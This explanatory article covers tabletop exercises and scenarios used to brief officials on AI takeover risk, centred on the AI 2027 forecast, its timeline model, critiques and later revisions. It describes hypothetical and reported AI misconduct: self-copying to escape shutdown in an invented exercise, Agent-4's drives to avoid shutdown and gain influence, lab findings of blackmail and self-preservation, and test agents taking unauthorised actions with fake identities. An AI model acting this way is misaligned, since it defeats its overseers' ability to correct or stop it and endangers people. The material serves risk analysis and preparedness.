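# Scenarios and tabletop exercises used to brief officials on AI takeover risk

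## What scenarios and tabletop exercises are

Scenarios and tabletop exercises are two ways of thinking through an event before it happens. A scenario is a concrete story of how events could unfold, with dates, actors and causes. A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people in assigned roles discuss a fictional situation and decide how to respond. Armies and emergency services have used both for decades. In the 2020s a few small groups of researchers began to apply them to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over decisions and humans can no longer take it back. The researchers hope to reach the officials who would have to respond.

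### The takeover argument in brief

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. Superintelligence would go further, far surpassing the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. An AI would need particular skills to escape human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, lists deception, long-range planning, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitors and copying itself to other machines.

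The argument also needs to explain why an AI would use those skills against its makers. Developers reward a modern AI's behaviour during training and hope it learns the right goals, rather than programming those goals directly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend is called misaligned. This agent was harmless, but a far more capable misaligned AI might not be, because even an AI without malice can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and avoids correction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out this reasoning under its usual name, instrumental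 convergence.

If AI systems do AI research, each advance could speed up the next. Researchers call the period in which this happens takeoff. In a fast takeoff, only months might pass between the first worrying sign and a system that nobody can correct. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, the length of task that AI agents can finish alone had already been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

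Competition discourages caution because a company that stops to investigate a strange result may lose customers to a rival, and a government that orders a halt may fear that another country will carry on. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI for higher-stakes work and give it wider permissions there.

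Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", which means a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. Takeover is its most extreme form and, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the one that people discussing the risk typically have in mind. Control could also be lost gradually without a misaligned AI, if institutions hand over so many decisions that nobody can follow them any more. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues cite some who think human extinction is plausible, and others who expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

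### Why it is hard to brief officials on this

Officials can study records of past earthquakes and bank runs, but there is no record of an AI takeover. The nearest substitute is laboratory work, in which researchers put AI systems into contrived situations and watch what they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists blackmail and attempted self-preservation among the behaviours observed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of this general sort and concluded that together they make loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies did well on whether its results would carry over to ordinary use. More research may not fix this, because no responsible researcher could run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. The review also covers only models available by mid-2025,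 which are well behind those of late 2026.

Small real-world incidents have begun to appear. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval, but a human maintainer refused it. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* (2026), an op-ed in Eurasia Review, recounts that the test deliberately allowed internet access, with some of the developers' safeguards off, and that the institute isolated the machines within an hour of noticing odd data transfers.

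On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, that would presumably count as a "deviation", the mildest of three degrees of loss of control. The second is "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, and the third is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Stix and colleagues drew up the scale because existing definitions disagree even on whether control can be regained. They worry that officials who hear "loss of control" too often for minor mishaps will stop listening. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

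A briefer on AI takeover risk can present an argument, some laboratory results and a disputed definition. A scenario or tabletop exercise adds what an official might see on a particular day and what they could do about it.

### Forecasts, possibilities and recommendations

Scenarios that look alike can be forecasts, possibilities or recommendations. A scenario forecast is its authors' best guess at what will happen. AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast from 2025, is an example. Other scenarios describe only what could happen, and their authors often write several so that planners can test a decision against each, a practice known as scenario planning. A third kind shows what its authors think people ought to do. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls AI 2027 descriptive and says the group's next big scenario will be prescriptive,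 showing roughly how the US government should act during takeoff. It also introduces scenario scrutiny, testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works.

A reader who confuses these can mistake a possibility or a proposal for a prediction.

Even a scenario that is its author's honest best guess will probably be wrong in some part. If a story rests on twenty independent claims, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all twenty hold is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, concedes in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few bounded predictions. He still defends writing scenarios, because an author who has to fill in every step may discover that an outcome which seemed crazy is coherent, or that a favourite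 one has plot holes nobody can fix. Scenarios also let two people who have been arguing about "fast" and "slow" takeoff each point to a story and find out whether they disagree.

### Discussions and games

FEMA, the US emergency management agency, distinguishes tabletop exercises from games in its *Exercise Descriptions*. In a basic tabletop exercise, the facilitator, who runs the session, presents a fixed situation and players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, scripted messages change the situation during play. A game explores the consequences of players' decisions, under rules and often with competing teams. A wargame is a game in which opposing players' decisions change what happens next, and it need not involve a war. In practice, people use these labels loosely, and many AI events billed as tabletop exercises have participants play rival companies and governments.

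What people can learn from a game depends on its purpose. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) distinguishes games for teaching, exploration and analysis. A teaching game makes an idea such as deterrence feel real to players. Testing them before and after can show whether they absorbed the idea, but not whether it is correct. An exploratory game typically produces a list of better questions. Officials or experts work through a problem while the organizers record which information they need before they can decide and which powers they find they lack.

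An analytical game tests a hypothesis, so its designers have to run the same game many times, with one factor present in some runs and absent in others, and randomly assign players to the two versions. Goldblum and Reddie did this with SIGNAL, a nuclear crisis game in which the designers control which weapons each player holds. They found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely.

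They complain that people keep drawing analytical conclusions from exploratory games, most of which run only once. A single run shows one potential future, but not whether it is likely. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a site for defence analysts, suggests that little has improved since. It reports that most of the self-described analytical games reviewed lacked adequate statistics or enough control runs. It adds that games push players towards action in a way real life does not, which is a problem when waiting is one of the main options, as it is here. If the AI side wins four games out of five, that result applies only to those rules, referees and players until somebody runs the comparison.

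### How an exercise runs

In an invented example, ten officials spend an afternoon working through a scenario about a fictional company, Halden AI. The organisers hand out a one-page description of the starting situation. It is March, Halden's newest model does most of the company's programming, and an engineer has found that the model opened an account with an outside cloud provider without being asked. Some players are presidential advisers, others speak for a foreign government, one runs Halden, and one runs its closest competitor. Another plays the AI and gets a private note about its goals.

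The exercise runs in turns, each covering a period of fictional time, which is a week in this example. In the first turn, the advisers want the model switched off. Halden's chief offers an internal review instead, because the competitor launches a product on Friday. The person playing the AI secretly tells the facilitator that the AI will copy itself to the outside account. The players then learn that a hospital network abroad has gone down for unknown reasons. Organisers call new information like this an inject.

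Someone must now decide what these moves achieve. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes the traditional method at the US Naval War College, in which players write orders, experts determine the outcomes of combat, and the game advances to the next turn. In a small exercise, the facilitator may decide the outcomes alone. Here, the facilitator rules that a shutdown order will take three days, because no player can name the office with the power to issue it, and that the AI needs only two days to finish copying, so the AI gets out before the order is issued.

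In the debrief, everyone steps out of role. The AI's player reads out the private note, the facilitator reveals that the hospital failure had nothing to do with Halden, and the players go over what they missed. An after-action report then summarizes what players said and did and the lessons drawn. FEMA's *HSEEP manual* (2020), its doctrine for exercises, pairs that report with an improvement plan so that someone tracks each correction until it is complete. Here the improvement plan might call for the government to settle who can order a shutdown and to write a playbook, which is a response plan prepared before a crisis.

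The afternoon produced two findings, one much more useful than the other. Ten officials could not say who has the authority to switch off the model, which is worth knowing about the real world even if the story is silly. The AI escaped because the facilitator set three days against two, so that result reflects the facilitator's choice. Goldblum and Reddie warn that whoever rules on moves can tilt a game, in the worst case towards an outcome that a sponsor wanted all along.

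### Who runs them and who comes

Research organisations run many of the AI exercises. RAND holds crisis games for American and European officials, and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, had overseen 43 games in four years by the time of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers also host games. A Montréal community group has advertised an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* with roles for the US government, China, an AI company and the press.

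Governments and companies also run their own exercises, usually on nearer-term dangers. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal simulation of an attack on AI systems at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. Participants included Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Axios reported in *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) that by October 2026 executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said it does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

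A simulation on 8 April 2025 dealt more directly with AI takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held it in Washington alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium that drew people from government, industry and universities. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first heard its research on AI risks and then took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, then signs of foreign interference, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then hints that China might have reached AGI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every case.

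The institute concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. The players' trouble with both is weak evidence for this, because the institute's staff wrote the speed and ambiguity into the scenario. Huang's remark is more useful, because anyone with access to the relevant agencies can check whether a plan exists.

### From RAND's political games to "What 2026 Looks Like"

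These methods predate their use for AI. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, reported on five years of work at RAND on games about foreign affairs. They claimed that the games taught players, tested strategies ahead of real events, and exposed problems that needed research, which are much the same benefits organisers claim now. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, a talk at the US Army War College, admitted that people found it odd for grown men to play such games. Businesses had a written counterpart, scenario planning, which the oil company Shell made famous in the 1970s by asking its managers to test their plans against several possible futures.

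Today's AI scenarios descend directly from *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo published on 6 August 2021, when he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He warned that he had made up a good deal to add detail and fully expected the real world to diverge quickly.

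Kokotajlo's story diverged from reality less than he feared. Looking back with Collier in 2026, he could point to correct predictions of the boom in chatbots, the shift from making models bigger to letting them work longer on an answer, and the arrival of useful AI assistants in 2026. But the chip shortage did not ease in 2024 as he had expected, and the flood of AI propaganda and the split of the internet into ideological territories mostly did not happen. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the US limited chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. Kokotajlo attributes the accuracy of some of his dates to luck.

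He had meant to continue the story until it reached extinction, utopia or something equally final. The published part stops in 2026, before any takeoff, so its success is evidence of his feel for products and markets, and only indirectly of his judgement about how an AI might escape control. He and his co-authors covered the later years in AI 2027.

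## AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the sequel that Kokotajlo promised in 2021. Published online on 3 April 2025, it follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 and beyond.

### How the authors made it

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 post, and he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, he left in mid-2024 after a public falling-out and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. Three others wrote the content with him: Eli Lifland, who tops the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student who forecasts chip production. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, then rewrote their text to make it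 engaging.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 forwards, one period at a time, as he had done in 2021. They then scrapped the draft and started again using the same method. They reached the catastrophic ending first, by repeatedly asking what would come next. They added the other branch later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, and they wrote it by looking for a way things could go better. The two endings therefore do not have quite the same standing as forecasts.

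The AI 2027 home page credits about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, while AI Futures Project's *About Us* page cites more than a dozen exercises and hundreds of reviewers. The reviewers thanked by name on the latter page include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, so being listed does not imply agreement. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, supplied independent estimates of timelines, takeoff and company revenue. The authors offered readers $100 for each error they found and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

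*AI 2027* presents its early chapters with more confidence than its later ones. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AI in the story changes those trends by speeding up research, and the writers thought it plausible that this stretch could run up to five times slower or faster. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors chose the broad lines they thought most likely (the timing, the misalignment, the government's involvement), then filled in details they knew to be unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of only 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AIs end up with.

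### From coding agents to Agent-4

AI 2027 opens with AI agents that can order a burrito or edit a program but often bungle the job. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, hoping to outrun its American rivals and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster, meaning that OpenBrain does as much of this research in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 calls this ratio of 1.5 the AI R&D progress multiplier. It covers only better training methods, which AI 2027 estimates make up about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI does not yet speed up.

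In mid-2026 China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort, and its spies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. In January 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The company's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but cannot tell whether it would try. OpenBrain briefs US officials, who are most interested in the model's hacking skills, and the President puts off any major step. China then steals Agent-2's weights, using an insider's credentials to copy the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers. The copying is slow enough to avoid a spike in network traffic and takes less than two hours.

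With a rival now trying to catch up, OpenBrain makes two breakthroughs in March. One lets the model reason in long strings of numbers instead of words, so researchers can no longer read its reasoning. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a great deal of computing power to get excellent answers from a model, trains a new model to reach the same answers with less, and repeats. The resulting model, Agent-3, is a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because experiments still need computing power and programming was never the only bottleneck.

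The safety team tries to make Agent-3 honest. It catches the model in fewer lies as training goes on, but cannot tell whether the model is becoming more honest or better at lying. By June the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's staff have nothing useful to add. In August the White House asks a small group of officials to plan for an AI that goes rogue. They agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody is sure what a plan to prevent an escape would look like.

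Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and gets a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. It ends up with drives to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid shutdown. It treats OpenBrain's rules roughly as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

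Evidence of this leaks to the press in October, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that China is about two months behind. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, people hand over more and more decisions, and by mid-2030 the AIs have destroyed humanity to make room for solar panels and data centres, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) recounts, following The Guardian. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee pulls back from Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in charge, though only a few of them hold power.

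The plot depends on AI research speeding up so sharply that the committee has weeks rather than years to decide. The authors published a quantitative model to support that pace.

### The timeline model

The model starts from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability succeeds at four out of five tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By METR's measure, time horizons doubled every seven months over the long run, but about every four months from 2024 on.

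The authors wanted to know when this trend would reach a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do any programming job the best engineer at an AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply. They guessed that it would need an 80 per cent horizon of a little over a year on METR's kind of task, which they thought equalled perhaps four months on messier real work.

AI 2027 starts the horizon at 30 minutes in the spring of 2025. To reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about 12 times. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take 48 months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in 2029. AI 2027 instead assumes that each doubling takes 15 per cent less time than the one before. It argues that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one day to two, that AI would increasingly help with the research, and that the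 recent trend was already faster than the older one. Under this assumption, the 12 doublings take about 23 months, so the superhuman coder arrives in the spring of 2027, as it does in the story.

A curve like this grows faster than an exponential and has a peculiar property. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. The time S needed for infinitely many doublings is

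S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + …

The terms after the first add up to 0.9S, so S = T + 0.9S, which gives S = 10T. If T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each term is 85 per cent of the one before, as in the story, the horizon becomes infinite after 6.7T, or about 27 months, and the formula gives no value beyond that date.

An infinite time horizon is more plausible than it sounds. If an AI can do whatever people can do, no task is too long for it, so full automation may not correspond to any finite horizon. The bigger problem is that the late doublings take almost no time, so AI's starting ability hardly affects the forecast date. Lowering the starting horizon by a factor of about a thousand, from 30 minutes to under two seconds, while keeping the first doubling at four months, adds ten doublings. On the story's trajectory, these delay the superhuman coder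 by only three months. The date therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve much more than on the measured starting horizon.

A separate calculation covers the rest of 2027. AI 2027 guesses that people working without AI would need about three and a half years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that outdoes the best humans at every part of AI research. It also guesses that the multiplier would be 5 at the start of that stretch and 25 at the end. At a constant multiplier of 5, the 42 months of work would take 8.4 months, and at 25 it would take 1.7. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25, the work takes about four months. Similar steps bring the story to superintelligence in December 2027. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody had measured a multiplier as high as 5.

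### titotal's critique and the revisions

The most thorough critique of the model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) worked through the roughly 300 lines of code and objected to much of it, above all to the faster-than-exponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, expresses the same suspicion of that curve, and its author had already tried the simulation with the probability of such growth set to roughly zero. titotal argued that a model should have strong conceptual reasons behind it, or fit past data, before anyone uses it to make decisions. Lifland published a corrected version on 8 June 2025, shortly before the critique came out. titotal acknowledged that it addressed some of the objections but thought most still stood.

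Lifland replied that the model was still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let people see where the dates came from and improve on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but thought the demand for a close fit to past data went too far in places. Forecasters of an unprecedented event have to rely on judgement, but the 300 lines of code make that judgement look more precise than it is, and titotal was right to criticise this.

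His team's own model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he says he is glad he chose the later date.

By then the team had largely stopped relying on time horizons. The August 2026 update lists "huge weaknesses" in the old method, including the difficulty of saying what horizon corresponds to automated coding. The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028.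 If the present uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives 2030. Current measurements affect this forecast, whereas they hardly affected the old curve. But the measurements are poor, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

A story this specific can be marked, and the authors have marked it themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated for each number how fast reality had moved compared with the story. Overall they got about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. With the August 2026 update added, the main comparisons look like this:

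| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
| Top US company leads its rivals by 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index |
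| China starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Leading company can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not |

The authors also judged most of their qualitative claims for 2025 to be on pace. Agents arrived, struggled to find ordinary users and became popular among programmers. The authors admit that some of these claims were easy to get right, because parts of the text described things that were already true in April 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, was more generous and concluded that events were about a month behind the scenario. That is closer to the authors' figure than it sounds, because the August predictions were for only about five months after publication.

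The 65 per cent figure depends on what is averaged. The authors averaged by category because 7 of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent. More seriously, neither average shows how far behind the scenario the most important number for the plot was. The authors estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had grown only about 17 per cent as much as the story required. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, after a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The result for one headline measurement was also unclear, because the authors' published graph contained an error. METR's time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model.

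Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, produced with the AI Futures Project and the organisers of a survey on AI in 2025, analyses that survey's forecasts of the kind of progress on which AI 2027 depends. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on the same programming test by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

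The gap narrowed in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July raising their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The authors were pleased with their early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", but called the chapter on China's awakening a miss.

On 5 November, METR published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR put the overall speed-up at about twofold, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold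 acceleration due to AI. That is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, on the measure that had lagged it most nine months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their own newer model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such an acceleration by November 2026.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone would fit the old pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The steeper line appears only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. OpenAI published richer data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its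 own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The case for slower or more ordinary change

Many people who doubt AI 2027 think the world is harder to change than the scenario assumes, and don't object to its code. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told The Guardian in January 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with real-world complexity, and that enormous inertia would delay full social change. Gary Marcus, the sceptical reviewer, dismissed the scenario as fiction and its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. HotNews.ro relays both comments.

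AI 2027 describes a takeoff inside one company, which keeps its best models to itself, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop it. By the time the public gets a cut-down Agent-3 in July 2027, algorithmic progress is already ten times faster. Murray's point about inertia is probably right about hospitals and ministries, but it works as an objection to the scenario only if AI research is itself the sort of messy work that AI handles badly.

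Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside two companies to argue that AI 2027 overestimates the length of task that AI models can complete. On real work, models reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one, and by Naam's account the original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high. Seven doublings would make up a hundredfold gap if the internal horizons grew as fast as the forecast ones, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

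The authors had allowed for a gap between tests and real work, but only a threefold one (a year against four months). In contrast to Naam, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts AI's horizon on random internal company tasks at a half or a third of its horizon on METR's tests, and finds no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. It also finds that on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tests. So a model's time horizon can be minutes or weeks depending on who picks the tasks. For takeoff, AI 2027's pace is believable if people can break most AI research into pieces that a computer can check, but Naam's minutes are the better guide if progress depends on choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong.

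Recent gains came with huge growth in spending and computing power, and Mother Jones notes that this growth may not continue. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation, but companies also spend on experiments and staff, so both findings can be true.

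### What the title meant

The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for the key milestone, though many readers took it as a date for the end of the world. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of reaching the milestone, were later. For the superhuman coder, the modes ranged from 2027 to 2028 and the medians from 2028 to 2030.

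The most likely year for an event is earlier than the median year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. A forecaster might give 5 per cent to 2026, 20 to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029, and spread the remaining half thinly over the decades after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of that year is only 25 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until the end of 2029. Writing a story forwards widens this gap. A step that will most likely take four months might take two, but it might also take three years, so a chain in which every step takes its most likely time finishes sooner than a typical chain would.

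In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction of doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, and attributed to Kokotajlo dates that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's settings. It concedes that the old medians were not displayed very prominently. The year in the scenario's title was the mode. The project had added an explanation to the scenario's opening page in November 2025.

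Underneath the confusion, their views really had moved. The medians below are for AGI, which they define here as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

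Lifland changed his forecast in mid-2025 partly because of the corrections to the timeline model. The forecasts changed direction in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because coding agents were progressing faster. Kokotajlo (2026) cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, to lower the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one.

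### The latest estimates

METR's report led the authors to revise their forecasts again, by much more than before. On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Their individual estimates of the chance that an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent. Kokotajlo told readers that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

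The authors checked the new date in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The runs of the authors' main model that match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is limited reassurance, because most of them rely on data from one company and the authors name the METR report as their biggest single reason for changing their minds. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3. The authors wrote the post in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

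Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

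## The tabletop exercise built on AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge at a single committee decision. The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise in which participants make that decision and many others that the scenario doesn't cover. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the project find the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might arrive.

### Roles, turns and dice

The AI Futures Project designed the exercise for 8 to 14 players and about four hours. In the version that Montréal's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* is based on, the players represent the US government, the leadership of a leading AI company, the company's safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The roles vary between sessions. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler recalls sitting opposite players in the roles of President and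 Chief of Staff, and next to a man who played the entire AI safety community.

Players are supposed to act as their characters would, given what those characters know and want. A turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months of fictional time. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, decides whether contested actions succeed, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. Four hours allows at most eight turns. Explanations and the debrief reduce that number, so a President who wants to change course has perhaps six chances to do it.

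Dice also determine the AI's goals, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to choose an AI's values reliably. The AI's player draws from a range of goals that are good, bad or mixed for humans, and the other players have to judge the AI by its behaviour. The AI's abilities follow the schedule in AI 2027 regardless of the draw, so the AI grows stronger every turn unless the players halt development.

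Volunteers freely adapt the exercise. A Munich group, which billed its own *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* as the first in Europe, later gave players ten minutes for each fictional month.

### Why the game now begins in 2028

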